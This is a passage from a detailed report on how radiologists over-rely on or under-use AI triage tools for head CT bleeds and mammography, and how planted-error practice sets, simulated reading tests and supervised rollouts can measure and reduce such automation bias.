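However, the stricter rule changes what counts as an error. Judging by the number of readings in the analysis, the AI was now "wrong" on 13 scans instead of 5. Raising the threshold can only change the AI's answer from "malignant" to "benign", so at least eight of those 13 scans must show cancers that the AI had rated 50% to 95% likely. A trainee who saw "80%" on the screen and diagnosed cancer was following the AI, but the second analysis counts this as overruling it. Much of the apparent improvement in catching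 errors could therefore be further evidence that trainees had become more willing to accept good advice.

In the second experiment, one group of trainees used the AI for the first 15 scans and then lost it. On the remaining 15 they were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never had AI. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, by contrast, people went on making the AI's mistakes after it was gone. The difference is most likely because the lung software was better than the trainees, so they could learn from it, whereas Vicente and Matute's participants could do their task almost perfectly without help and could learn only the AI's errors. An experienced radiologist reading head CTs may be more like Vicente and Matute's participants than like the trainees.

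Teaching everyone from the same AI-annotated cases could also be a drawback for departments where colleagues check each other's work. He and colleagues calculated how well groups of three trainees would do by majority vote. Because the trainees tended to make mistakes on the same scans, the groups did worse than if their errors had been independent. The loss was 5.1 percentage points for trainees who never had AI and 6.4 points for those who had it only in the workshop. The difference is small, but it may be a reason to give radiologists partly different practice cases.

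### Proposals for training on planted errors

The closest published plan for doctors concerns a different kind of AI, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In *From authoring to editing*, Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) propose that, after a simulated consultation, trainees review draft notes with planted errors, including invented facts, inaccuracies and omissions. Trainees would start with a single type of error and a known correct answer, then move on to subtler and more varied errors.

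Later exercises would mix consultations that the AI usually handles well, such as a straightforward conversation with one patient, with ones it handles badly, such as several people talking at once. Trainees would decide whether to use, edit or reject the note. They would also rate how confident they were that they had caught the errors, and then see how many they had caught. This last step would address people's tendency to misjudge how carefully they check, which neither the spacecraft training nor the lung workshop tackled directly.

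Raka and colleagues propose this and call for trials. They report that no study has measured whether trainees catch errors in the AI-written notes they sign. They also looked at public information from the 25 US medical schools with the most federal research funding and found only two that had formally built AI into the core curriculum.

The case for using such practice in triage therefore depends on combining evidence from different settings. The spacecraft experiments tested practice on failures with engineering students, while the medical trainees who read scans in the lung experiments had no such practice. Neither set of experiments involved a triage tool or compared radiologists who had practised on planted errors with radiologists who had not.

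Such a trial could use Bahner's design almost unchanged. All the radiologists would hear the same warning and read the same practice scans. Half would see the tool make errors on some of those scans, and the other half would see output that the researchers had corrected. Both groups would then read new scans, including some where the tool missed a bleed or flagged one that wasn't there. Because both groups would have had the same amount of reading practice, any difference in how many errors they caught would be due to seeing the tool fail during practice, or to chance.

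### Which failures to show

Randomly chosen cases are a poor way to teach a tool's weaknesses. At a hospital where 10% of head CTs show bleeding and the tool misses one bleed in ten, a random set of 50 scans has about a 60% chance of containing no missed bleeds, though it would contain two or three false flags on average. A radiologist practising on that set would learn something about false flags but probably nothing about misses, so trainers have to choose cases that include them.

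Scans that the hospital's own tool got wrong make better practice cases than altered scans, because they show where the tool tends to fail. Removing the flag from a scan that the tool flagged is the simplest way to create a missed bleed, but it can make the tool appear to miss a large, obvious bleed that it would never miss in practice. Radiologists would then get the wrong idea of how the tool fails, and might search for the wrong things.

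Clinicians can learn more from such examples than from an error rate. The AI in Vicente and Matute's study always failed on the same kind of picture, so seeing a few of those pictures with the right answers would probably have helped participants more than being told a percentage. The Dutch lung-nodule tutorials used example scans in this way.

But single examples can mislead. If a trainer shows one thin bleed that the tool missed, radiologists may conclude that it misses all thin bleeds. Also showing a slightly thicker one that it caught gives them a better idea of how thin a bleed it can detect. The set should include some misses that fit no pattern too, since the spacecraft students' narrow learning suggests that people may check only the kinds of cases where they have seen failures.

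### A sample practice set

The following set of 120 head CTs is an untested illustration. It introduces error types one at a time, as Raka and colleagues suggest for notes, and mixes them later. "Missed bleeds" are unflagged scans that show bleeding.

| Part | Correct flags | False flags | Missed bleeds | Unflagged, no bleeding | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 | After each scan |
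| 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 | After each scan |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 9 | After all 20 scans |
| Test | 15 | 10 | 10 | 25 | At the end |

The scans appear in a copy of the hospital's worklist, with the flagged ones at the top. They include a mix of routine findings as well as bleeding. At three minutes a scan, the whole set takes six hours, so a department would spread it over several sessions.

Suppose that in part 1 a radiologist opens an unflagged scan of a 74-year-old woman who has fallen. The scan shows a thin layer of blood against the inside of the skull, but the radiologist reports the scan as normal. The feedback shows the missed blood beside a similar bleed that the tool flagged. It also shows, from the image viewer's log, whether the radiologist opened the slices with the missed blood. A radiologist who didn't open them needs to search more completely, while one who did may benefit more from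 practice in recognising thin bleeds.

In part 2, the tool flags a scan because of an old calcium deposit. The radiologist opens it promptly, compares it with a scan from two years earlier, sees the same bright spot and reports no bleeding. The feedback confirms that this was the right response, including opening the scan promptly. Without that reassurance, radiologists who see a run of false flags could learn to leave flagged scans waiting.

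Part 3 delays feedback because radiologists at work don't find out after every scan whether they were right. Before seeing their results, participants estimate what percentage of the bleeds they found. Someone who guesses 95% but found 70% learns about their own checking as well as about the tool.

The test needs a separate pass mark for each type of scan:

| Type of scan in the test | Correct report | Pass mark |
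|---|---|---|
| Flagged, bleeding present | Bleeding | 14 of 15 |
| Flagged, no bleeding | No bleeding | 8 of 10 |
| Unflagged, bleeding present | Bleeding | 8 of 10 |
| Unflagged, no bleeding | No bleeding | 23 of 25 |

A single mark would hide the errors that matter most. A radiologist who overlooked six of the ten bleeds the AI missed but got everything else right would score 54 out of 60, or 90%. Separate marks also reveal over-reporting, because someone who reports bleeding whenever in doubt will fail on the scans without any.

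These numbers are only a starting point. Before using the set, the department should have several colleagues read the test scans without the tool. Bleeds that most of them miss belong in a course on reading head CTs, because missing one is weak evidence of how a radiologist uses the tool. If colleagues without the tool find about nine in ten of the remaining bleeds, a mark of eight is reasonable.

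With only ten missed bleeds, luck strongly affects the result. A radiologist who finds 90% of them in the long run has a 93% chance of finding at least eight, but one who finds only 60% still has a 17% chance. Adding a second test with ten new missed bleeds, and requiring 16 of the 20, would raise the first chance to 96% and cut the second to 5%. Putting all 20 in one test would be quicker but would make the tool look even less reliable. Ten of the 35 unflagged scans already show bleeding, compared with about one in 86 at the hospital with 10% prevalence. The trainer should give radiologists the hospital's real figures at the end, so that they don't expect the test's error rate at work.

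## Can a simulated reading test predict safe use in hospital?

Practice sets teach individual radiologists, but before a hospital switches on a triage tool, it also needs to know whether its radiologists will miss more bleeds on unflagged scans than they would without the tool. The hospital can check this without risk to patients by running a simulated reading test, provided it tests the radiologists and the tool together. Testing each alone wouldn't reveal losses in detection like those Taib's group found on cancers the software missed.

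A bad result in a simulated reading test is a good reason to worry, but a good result is weaker evidence that clinicians will use the AI safely in hospital. This is partly because the samples are small and partly because most differences between a test and a working day probably make readers look more careful than they are.

### Why the test needs planted errors

At 2% prevalence, 20 of every 1,000 head CTs show bleeding, and a tool with 90% sensitivity misses 2 of them. To see how its radiologists handle 20 such misses, a hospital would need 10,000 ordinary scans on average, or about 14,000 to be 95% sure of getting 20. At three minutes a scan, one radiologist would take 500 hours to read 10,000. Planting errors in a simulated test cuts the reading time to a few days.

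Some departments could collect real misses faster. *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* describes 4,946 consecutive emergency head CTs, of which 267 (5.4%) showed confirmed bleeding. The AI missed 33 bleeds that radiologists had reported, or one for every 150 scans. At that rate, the department would have collected 20 misses in about 3,000 scans.

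The researchers knew about those 33 bleeds only because a radiologist had found them, which is a drawback in test cases. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, two radiologists and three AI programs assessed 3,902 head CTs. The researchers re-examined only the 385 scans that at least one of the five had called positive, and confirmed 176 bleeds. Both radiologists had missed eight of these. If all five had missed a bleed, the scan would have counted as normal.

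A test set built from radiologists' reports will leave out the bleeds that are hardest to see and make readers look more accurate than they are. The hospital can partly correct for this by adding scans from patients whose bleeding was found later, for instance on a repeat CT.

### Building the test

The table shows an untested example of a case mix. The last column shows what radiologists would see, on average, in 300 consecutive scans at 2% prevalence, with a tool that has 90% sensitivity and 94% specificity.

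| Type of scan | Test of 300 scans | 300 ordinary scans |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, bleeding present | 30 | about 5 |
| Flagged, no bleeding | 30 | about 18 |
| Unflagged, bleeding present | 30 | fewer than 1 |
| Unflagged, no bleeding | 210 | about 276 |

The scans should come from the hospital's own archive, with the tool's real output, the doctor's request and any previous images. Some should show strokes, fractures or tumours, so that radiologists can't pass the test by looking only for blood. As in Dratsch's experiment, most of the planted errors should come in the later part of the test, after radiologists have formed the expectations they would have at work.

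The worklist should behave like a real one, with new scans arriving during the session and flagged ones moving to the top. Colleagues should telephone with questions at set times, because competing tasks encourage complacency.

Each radiologist also reads the same scans without the tool, in order of arrival and with the same interruptions. Half start with the tool and half without it, so that a general change between rounds isn't mistaken for an effect of the tool. A third condition could reorder the queue without displaying any flags. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* describes a tool for detecting brain bleeding that was deployed this way, without the radiologists knowing that software had reordered their list. The large time saving mentioned earlier is good evidence about the effect of reordering the queue, but it can't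 show how radiologists respond to a flag.

Readers also need a gap between rounds to forget the cases, such as the six weeks that Taib's group left. Atman and colleagues avoided the need for a gap by using two versions of their survey and showing each resident only one. Cases that came with a sound AI estimate in one version came with a misleading estimate in the other. The researchers therefore had to compare different residents' answers to the same case, so differences in skill added noise.

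The hospital then scores the four types of scan separately and records how quickly radiologists open the flagged ones. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) used similar categories in four experiments with 152 non-experts. Each participant searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. A message beside the image warned of cancer for 20 of those 30 and for 90 of the cancer-free mammograms. Like a triage flag, it gave no location.

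Participants still relied on the message too much, although nothing on the image drew their attention. They missed fewer cancers when the message was definite ("Cancer Present" instead of "Cancer Likely") and appeared only as a warning, instead of with every mammogram. Small differences in display can change the result, so a hospital should test the exact display its radiologists will use.

### How much does a perfect score prove?

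Suppose a radiologist finds all 30 of the planted misses. If, in the long run, they overlook a share $m$ of such bleeds, the probability of finding all $n$ in a test is $(1-m)^n$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of $m$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-m)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 30 bleeds, the bound is 9.5%. The radiologist could still be overlooking almost one in ten.

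| Planted misses, all found | Share the radiologist could still overlook |
|---|---|
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 30 | up to 9.5% |
| 59 | up to 5% |
| 299 | up to 1% |

If a radiologist overlooked one bleed in 30, the bound would rise to about 15%. Testing more radiologists on the same scans adds limited evidence, because ten perfect scores would be 300 correct readings of the same 30 bleeds. The tool may also miss kinds of bleed that the set doesn't contain.

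A hospital that does 20,000 head scans a year at 2% prevalence can expect its tool to miss about 40 bleeds. If radiologists overlook 10% of those, four patients a year will have a bleed that neither the tool nor the radiologist found. Radiologists might have missed some of those four without the tool as well. In the study of 4,946 emergency scans, radiologists missed 29 of the 267 confirmed bleeds in their reports, or 10.9%. Only the comparison without AI can show whether the tool leads radiologists to miss more bleeds.

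That comparison also needs enough cases. In the earlier example of separate scoring, a radiologist found 32 of 40 unflagged bleeds with the tool hidden and 26 with it visible. Suppose the radiologist found 8 bleeds only without the tool and 2 only with it. If the tool made no difference, chance would still produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time, so this fall of 15 percentage points would be inconclusive for one radiologist. A hospital should pool results from several radiologists and use an analysis that accounts for differences between readers and between scans.

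### Simulations without a human reader

Other simulations of triage replace the radiologist with a computer model. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated 11,000 days of a Hamburg hospital's queue, with about a million chest X-rays. They drew reporting times from the hospital's records, which included breaks and phone calls.

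Prioritisation more than halved the average time to a report on a collapsed lung. But the longest time rose from 890 to 1,178 minutes, because the AI missed 18% of collapsed lungs and sent those X-rays to the back of the queue. Moving any X-ray to the front once it had waited too long reduced the longest time to 979 minutes and raised the average only from 35.6 to 38.5 minutes.

A model can also show harm to patients whom a trial of one tool might overlook. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) simulated several triage tools sharing one queue. Patients whose condition a tool could identify could be seen sooner, but those whose condition no tool covered risked longer delays.

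The time saved depends heavily on how busy the department is. *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) assumed that scans arrive at random and that reading times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are long. Under the same assumptions, with one radiologist who can read $\mu$ scans an hour and is busy for a fraction $\rho$ of the time, the average wait without prioritisation is

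$$\text{average wait} = \frac{\rho}{\mu(1-\rho)}$$

If a radiologist can read ten scans an hour and is busy half the time, a scan waits six minutes on average. If the radiologist is busy 90% of the time, the average wait is 54 minutes, so a triage tool could save urgent scans up to nine times as much waiting time. This helps explain why simulation results vary so much. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a simulation in which the average delay for critical chest X-rays fell from 11.2 to 2.7 days, which could happen only in a department with a huge backlog.

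In the 2023 model, each scan took the same time to read with and without the tool. In practice, radiologists who skim unflagged scans will get through the queue faster. A hospital that looked only at waiting times could mistake the time saved by less careful reading for a benefit of the tool.

*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* studied real radiologists but measured only turnaround time. Eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays during ordinary work, then reported the same ones again at least four weeks later from an AI-sorted list. The average time from the start of a session to a finished report fell from 711 to 42 minutes for critical X-rays and from 826 to 88 minutes for normal ones. Reordering alone should have delayed the normal ones, so most of the saving must have come from something else, probably the AI's help in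 drafting the reports.

Radiologists' median time on an X-ray that the AI classed as normal fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds. Only 33 of the 1,054 reports included a finding that the AI had not suggested. The AI may have missed very little, or the radiologists may have stopped looking. The study had no planted misses, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Do radiologists read differently in a test?

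Radiologists are probably more careful when they know they are being observed, so the test would overstate how well they perform in hospital. The effect of having no real patients at risk is harder to predict. Some radiologists may make less effort because no patient depends on them. Others may report doubtful findings more readily because nobody will have an unnecessary scan or treatment as a result, which would raise both the number of bleeds they find and the number of false alarms.

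Two studies compared how radiologists read mammograms in the laboratory and in the clinic, and they reached opposite results. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur and colleagues had nine experienced radiologists read the same mammograms in both settings. The radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic and differed less from one another. In *Screening Mammography* (2013), Soh, Lee and colleagues had ten expert screen readers each reread 200 mammograms from their own past work. Of 15 comparisons between a reader's clinical and test performance, four showed a significant difference in an overall accuracy score, and the score was higher in the test in all four.

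The studies' designs may explain why their results disagree. Soh and colleagues point out that Gur's radiologists had computer-aided detection in the clinic but not in the laboratory. Soh's design has a bias in the other direction. A full set contained ten cancers that the reader had originally found and ten that they had missed, which fixed their clinical sensitivity at 50%. Experts don't usually miss half of all cancers, so their scores would tend to rise on a second reading even if the test didn't change how they read.

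Soh's results are more encouraging about the decisions themselves. Agreement between clinical and test decisions was 0.72 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect, as long as readers had the patients' previous images. When another group of experts took the same test twice, agreement between their two attempts was only 0.77. Test decisions therefore matched clinical decisions almost as closely as they matched decisions on a repeat test. But agreement was weaker for some individuals, so a hospital can trust its radiologists' average score more than any one person's.

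### Rare findings are easier to miss

High disease prevalence is the best-documented reason why readers can seem more accurate in a test than they are in practice. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half showing cancer, to a US hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Even so, only about 1% of all the mammograms showed cancer. Fourteen radiologists shared the work, and each added mammogram went to one of them. Six of them later read all 100 in a laboratory, knowing they were in a study.

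The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during ordinary work and 12% in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed at work were found by all six laboratory readers. False alarms were more common in the laboratory (27%) than at work (20%), though that difference could be due to chance.

The setting changed along with the prevalence in Evans's experiment, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. However, laboratory experiments that varied only prevalence support rarity as an explanation. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage check in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

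A triage tool could strengthen this effect. It flags most of the bleeds, so bleeding is even rarer among unflagged scans than in the whole worklist. At 2% prevalence, about 0.2% of unflagged scans show bleeding, compared with 12.5% in the sample test, which is nearly 60 times as high. A radiologist who searches unflagged scans carefully in the test may search them less thoroughly after months in which almost none of them shows a bleed.

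High prevalence can also distort comparisons of reading with and without AI. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compared a reader study of 758 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, with the original screening decisions.

| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, no AI | 64% | 96% |
| Reader study, no AI | 84% | 67% |
| Reader study, with AI | 78% | 85% |
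| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

In the reader study, radiologists missed more cancers but raised fewer false alarms with AI than without it. Compared with the original screening, radiologists with AI found more cancers and raised more false alarms. The results reversed because radiologists without AI called 59% of the mammograms suspicious in the reader study, compared with 34% in the original screening. The AI had been set up for an ordinary screening population and seems to have moved radiologists back towards their usual threshold.

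The distortion may differ for head CTs. *Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)* (2026) found that AI raised sensitivity and lowered specificity when 30 readers interpreted 150 scans with and without it. Of those scans, 98 (65%) showed a critical abnormality. These results alone don't show how much the readers' threshold had already shifted because abnormalities were so common.

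Researchers also cannot remove the problem by recalculating accuracy for a lower prevalence. *Deep Learning System Boosts Radiologist Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* estimated that radiologists without the software would have an accuracy of 81.65% at 2% prevalence. This figure is the sum of their test sensitivity (89.86%) weighted by 2% and their test specificity (81.48%) weighted by 98%. The calculation corrects for the case mix but assumes that radiologists would read scans the same way if bleeds were rare.

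### Unrealistic errors and sham AI

The sample test makes the tool look much worse than it is, since half the bleeds have no flag. Readers who notice will trust it less and search unflagged scans harder, so the test will underestimate omission errors at work. They may also gain less from the tool's correct flags, in which case the test would underestimate its benefits too. Spreading the 30 planted misses over several months of practice sessions would help, but each radiologist would have to read many more scans.

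Sham AI, in which researchers invent the output, can bias a test in either direction. If the errors are too obvious, readers will catch them more easily than real ones. Readers who suspect a trick may also ignore the output. One of Bernstein's six radiologists, whom the researchers later excluded, may have done this. But a sham label can also be more persuasive than a real tool, as the spoken "normal" in Bernstein's experiment may have been. Recorded output from the hospital's own tool avoids most of these problems.

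*Augmentation or erosion?* treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses. That may be too cautious when a hospital is deciding whether to deploy a tool and the simulated result is bad. If radiologists miss many more unflagged bleeds with the tool than without it, even in a quiet room where bleeds are common and they know they are being checked, there is little reason to expect them to do better on a busy night.

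### What regulators expect

Device regulators already use simulation, though mainly to find flaws in a product's design. The FDA's guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) describes a final validation test, usually under simulated conditions, in which representative users try the finished product in a realistic setting. They perform its critical tasks, those in which a mistake could cause serious harm, while testers watch for errors and ask participants why they happened. The guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user group.

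A test with 15 people can reveal a confusing alert or a flag that nobody notices, but it is too small to show that a rare error is rare enough. If 15 radiologists each see one unflagged bleed and all of them find it, the same formula gives an upper bound of 18% for the share of radiologists who would miss that bleed.

Under its rules for triage software, the FDA asks manufacturers for evidence of effective triage, such as a shorter time to review, and of the software's accuracy when tested without a reader. Neither measures whether readers become less careful with unflagged scans.

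Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, as adopted in 2024, requires that the people overseeing high-risk systems be able to remain aware of automation bias and to disregard or override the output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Neither article specifies a reading test or an acceptable rate of overlooked findings, so a department that wants direct evidence of competent oversight would have to set both itself.

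## What happens to trust and use under supervision in working departments?

Radiologists who do well in a simulated test still have to use the tool in clinical practice, where bleeds are rarer and feedback is slower. A hospital can supervise this stage by running the tool without showing radiologists its results, switching it on for a few readers first, adding a second reader, or regularly reviewing scans on which the tool and the radiologist disagreed. None of the studies below compared any of these with switching the tool on for everyone, so they can show what happened in working departments but not whether supervision caused it.

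### Running the tool unseen

In shadow running, the tool analyses live scans, but the hospital hides the output from the clinicians treating the patients and later compares it with their reports. Suppose a hospital does this for 5,000 head CTs, 2% of which show a bleed, using the tool from the earlier example (90% sensitivity, 94% specificity). The tool will flag about 90 of the 100 bleeds and about 294 scans without bleeding. The hospital learns that about 23% of flags are correct on its own patients, and it can teach with up to ten bleeds that the tool missed.

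The radiologists learn nothing from this unless someone shows them the results, and they get no practice in responding to flags.

Shadow running can also provide a control group for live use. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, German radiologists read 260,739 examinations with an AI's output and 201,079 without it. The AI also analysed the second group, so the examinations it rated normal can be used to compare radiologists who could see that rating with those who couldn't. The rates below are calculated from the study's counts.

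| Per 10,000 examinations the AI rated normal | Rating visible | Rating hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to a consensus discussion | 519 | 509 |
| Woman recalled for further tests | 123 | 108 |
| Cancer confirmed | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists who could see the rating were no less likely to question it, but they found fewer cancers. They may have relied on the absence of a flag. However, there were only 45 cancers in total, and chance would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time. The groups also differed from the start, with the AI rating 59.4% of examinations normal in one and 53.3% in the other. The study attributes this difference to a bias in radiologists' reading behaviour.

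If the gap is real, it amounts to about 16 cancers in the group with AI. The same software prompted radiologists to reconsider 2,233 examinations. They accepted 1,077 of these prompts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, although a second radiologist might have found some of those cancers anyway. The AI could well be beneficial overall, but a department would still want to know about those 16 cancers.

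### Starting small

A pilot lets a few radiologists work with live flags while the rest of the department works as before. In *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, five radiologists were trained and given a pop-up that could sound an alert when the software flagged a head CT for bleeding. They opened flagged outpatient and inpatient scans sooner, but the reduction in waiting time for emergency scans was not statistically significant.

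*Active Reprioritization of the Reading Worklist Using Artificial Intelligence* (O'Neill, Xi and colleagues, 2020) describes how a busy academic neuroradiology practice introduced AI triage in three stages between September 2017 and March 2019. The practice first showed flags for bleeding in a pop-up on a side monitor, then marked the flagged scans in the worklist, and finally moved them up the queue. Only the last stage shortened waiting times, according to Radiology Business' *Artificial intelligence prioritizes radiologists' CT work list, reducing turnaround and wait times*.

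Telling these radiologists about a flag did not get the scan opened sooner. They may not have trusted the flags, may have missed the pop-up, or may have preferred to work through the list in order. O'Neill's group compared each stage with earlier records, so growing familiarity could also have contributed to the improvement in the last stage. But the improvement came suddenly when the queue changed, which fits the simpler explanation that the software now determined which scan they opened next.

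The five pilot radiologists did respond to a pop-up. Their training or the sound might explain the difference, but so might enthusiasm, since radiologists who join a pilot are often keener than their colleagues. A department that pilots a tool with its most interested radiologists may overestimate how well the others will respond.

### Checking the disagreements

A second reader can catch errors before they harm a patient, and a regular review can show the first reader whether they or the tool was right. The two often overlap, because scans on which the tool and the radiologist disagree are the obvious ones to send to a second reader.

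*Advanced machine learning in action* shows why someone should review a tool's apparent false flags. At Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, software upgraded 94 of 347 routine head CTs to urgent. Radiologists reported bleeding in 60 of these, so the other 34 appeared to be false flags. A blinded second reader judged that four of the 34 probably did show bleeding. Without that review, the radiologists would have counted four of their own probable misses as the tool's errors and trusted it less.

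Reviewing rejected flags does not show staff what the tool misses, however. To learn about misses, the department has to collect unflagged scans in which a radiologist found bleeding. Bleeds that both the tool and the radiologist missed are much harder to find. If radiologists overlook 10% of the bleeds the tool misses, then at 2% prevalence only about one in 4,600 unflagged scans reported as clear will contain a bleed. Re-reading a random sample would rarely find any, so later scans and patients who return with symptoms are better sources.

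The Maryland study of brain-bleed triage used a panel to assess disagreements between the AI and the radiologists' reports. It covered 9,954 scans, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*. Radiologists' accuracy was 99.5% without AI and 99.2% with it. Their specificity was 99.8% without AI and 99.3% with it, which means they wrongly reported bleeding in about two of every 1,000 clear scans without the tool and seven with it. Some of the extra errors may be commission errors, but the phases with and without AI were separate, and other things may have changed between them.

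A vendor's account, *Multistage AI driven workflow improves general radiologist screening mammography performance*, describes a larger system of second readers, with 95 radiologists at 109 US facilities. Software marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and breast-imaging experts reviewed possible missed findings. The study compared results before and after the marks and expert review were introduced together, so it can't show how much either contributed. It also can't show whether the first readers improved, because an expert's correction protects the patient even if the first reader never hears about it.

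### Under-use in Stockholm

The ScreenTrustCAD trial in Stockholm provides some of the best evidence that radiologists can also give a tool too little weight. Two radiologists and an AI program each assessed mammograms from 54,991 women between April 2021 and June 2022. Radiologists then discussed the flagged examinations and decided which women to recall. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reproduces the recall figures from the trial team's paper in the journal *Radiology*. The last column is calculated from the other two.

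| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled | Recalled women with cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | about 5 |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | about 10 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | about 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | about 97 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | about 282 |

When only the AI had flagged a mammogram, the radiologists recalled the woman about a third as often as when only a colleague had. Yet the AI's flags led them to find twice as many cancers. The researchers concluded that radiologists relied less on the AI than on each other, which could reduce its benefit.

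They also acknowledged that the AI's flags might have involved signs that are harder for a radiologist to see. In that case, the group may have judged each image fairly and found nothing to act on. The high cancer rate among recalled women, 22%, doesn't show that many of the women who weren't recalled had cancer too, because the radiologists may have recalled only the most obvious of the AI's cases.

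The important figure is how many of the women the radiologists didn't recall had cancer. Of every 1,000 women flagged only by the AI, the radiologists recalled 46, found about 10 cancers and did not recall the other 954. If 1% of those 954 had cancer, the radiologists missed about as many cancers as they found. The researchers planned to count cancers diagnosed before the next screening round, which would help to show whether this happened.

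The German radiologists responded more readily to prompts, which led to recalls in 24% of the examinations where they appeared. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the programs may have used different thresholds. A prompt during the reading also calls for one radiologist to take another look, whereas in Stockholm a group had to agree on a finding that neither original reader had reported.

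The Stockholm AI was useful despite being under-used. In the main trial, replacing one of the two radiologists with the AI increased the number of cancers found by 4%. Imaging Technology News (2024), in an article based on an announcement by the AI's manufacturer, reports that the hospital later made this replacement permanent in its screening programme.

Stated trust among Swedish breast radiologists was rather different. Högberg, Larsson and Lång (2024), in *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, surveyed them in late 2021, while the trial was under way. Forty-seven of about 105 answered, and 53.2% of those said they would trust an AI's assessments to a high or somewhat high degree. The Stockholm radiologists may not have shared that view, but they could also have trusted AI in principle and still seen nothing suspicious on the mammograms it flagged.

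### What readers did with flags on chest X-rays

Most prospective studies of triage record how long reports took but include little information about what readers did with the flags. The Singapore study *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* is a partial exception. Its eight radiologists attended a training session and had a month to get used to the system. They then had to accept or reject each finding the software suggested for the report.

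The clinicians removed at least one AI suggestion in 492 of 1,054 reports (46.7%), which the study presents as indirect evidence that they stayed vigilant. This is good evidence that they didn't accept everything, but the system prompted them to judge each suggestion, so they had a reason to look at what the AI had marked. Nothing comparable prompted them to look for what it had missed, which may help explain why they so rarely added a finding. Agreement with the software ranged from 78.2% for nodules to 99.1% for collapsed lungs. The study didn't assess accuracy, so it can't show how many of the removals were right.

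The hospital had already evaluated the triage software on its own patients. AuntMinnie's *AI performs well triaging lung x-rays in real-world settings* reports that this earlier study covered 20,944 chest X-rays with reports approved by 43 radiologists, and that sensitivity ranged from 82% to 93% across the triage categories. These figures give a department a sound starting point for teaching, provided the radiologists didn't see the AI's category before writing the reports used as the standard.

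The LungIMPACT trial in England randomised whether AI prioritised chest X-rays requested by family doctors, and covered 93,326 X-rays from five groups of hospitals (UHB, *AI driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*). Reports came sooner with prioritisation, but the median time to a CT was 53 days with or without it (ReachMD, *AI Chest X-Ray Prioritization Did Not Shorten Lung Cancer Pathway*, 2026). Woznitza, Smith and colleagues advise against worklist prioritisation in this setting (*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, 2026). Radiologists can respond to flags as intended and still not help patients if the long wait comes after the report.

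The AI and the radiologists' reports also disagreed often. Those disagreements would be useful teaching material once follow-up had shown who was right.

The evidence on clots in the lungs is again mainly about speed. *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* cites a deployment in which the median turnaround for correctly flagged scans of cancer patients fell from several days to 91 minutes. The drop suggests that somebody acted on the flags, but it doesn't show how carefully they read the flagged scans or the unflagged ones.

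### Teleradiologists and a brain-bleed tool

Surveys of a tool's daily users can at least show how they see it. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026) surveyed radiologists who read scans remotely for a national US network. The software, CINA, had FDA clearance and displayed its findings over the head CT during reading. It could also help prioritise scans, but the radiologists were judging something closer to a detection aid than a simple triage flag.

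Sixty-five radiologists answered the survey, 23 of them neuroradiologists. Del Gaizo and colleagues don't report how many they invited, so the response rate is unknown. Radiologists with complaints may have been more likely to reply.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| The tool correctly identifies most bleeds | 32.3% |
| It rarely misses clinically important bleeds | 43.1% |
| False flags are infrequent enough to be acceptable | 18.5% |
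| I trust it when it agrees with my reading | 50.8% |
| I trust it when it conflicts with my first impression | 3.1% |
| Time spent on false flags outweighs the benefits | 33.8% |
| It makes me less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift | 35.4% |
| I search less thoroughly when it labels a scan negative | 6.2% |

Those who didn't agree include people who chose "neutral", so the first row doesn't mean that two-thirds thought the tool missed most bleeds. In written comments, radiologists blamed false flags on calcium deposits and image artefacts, and some said the AI's output arrived after they had dictated the report.

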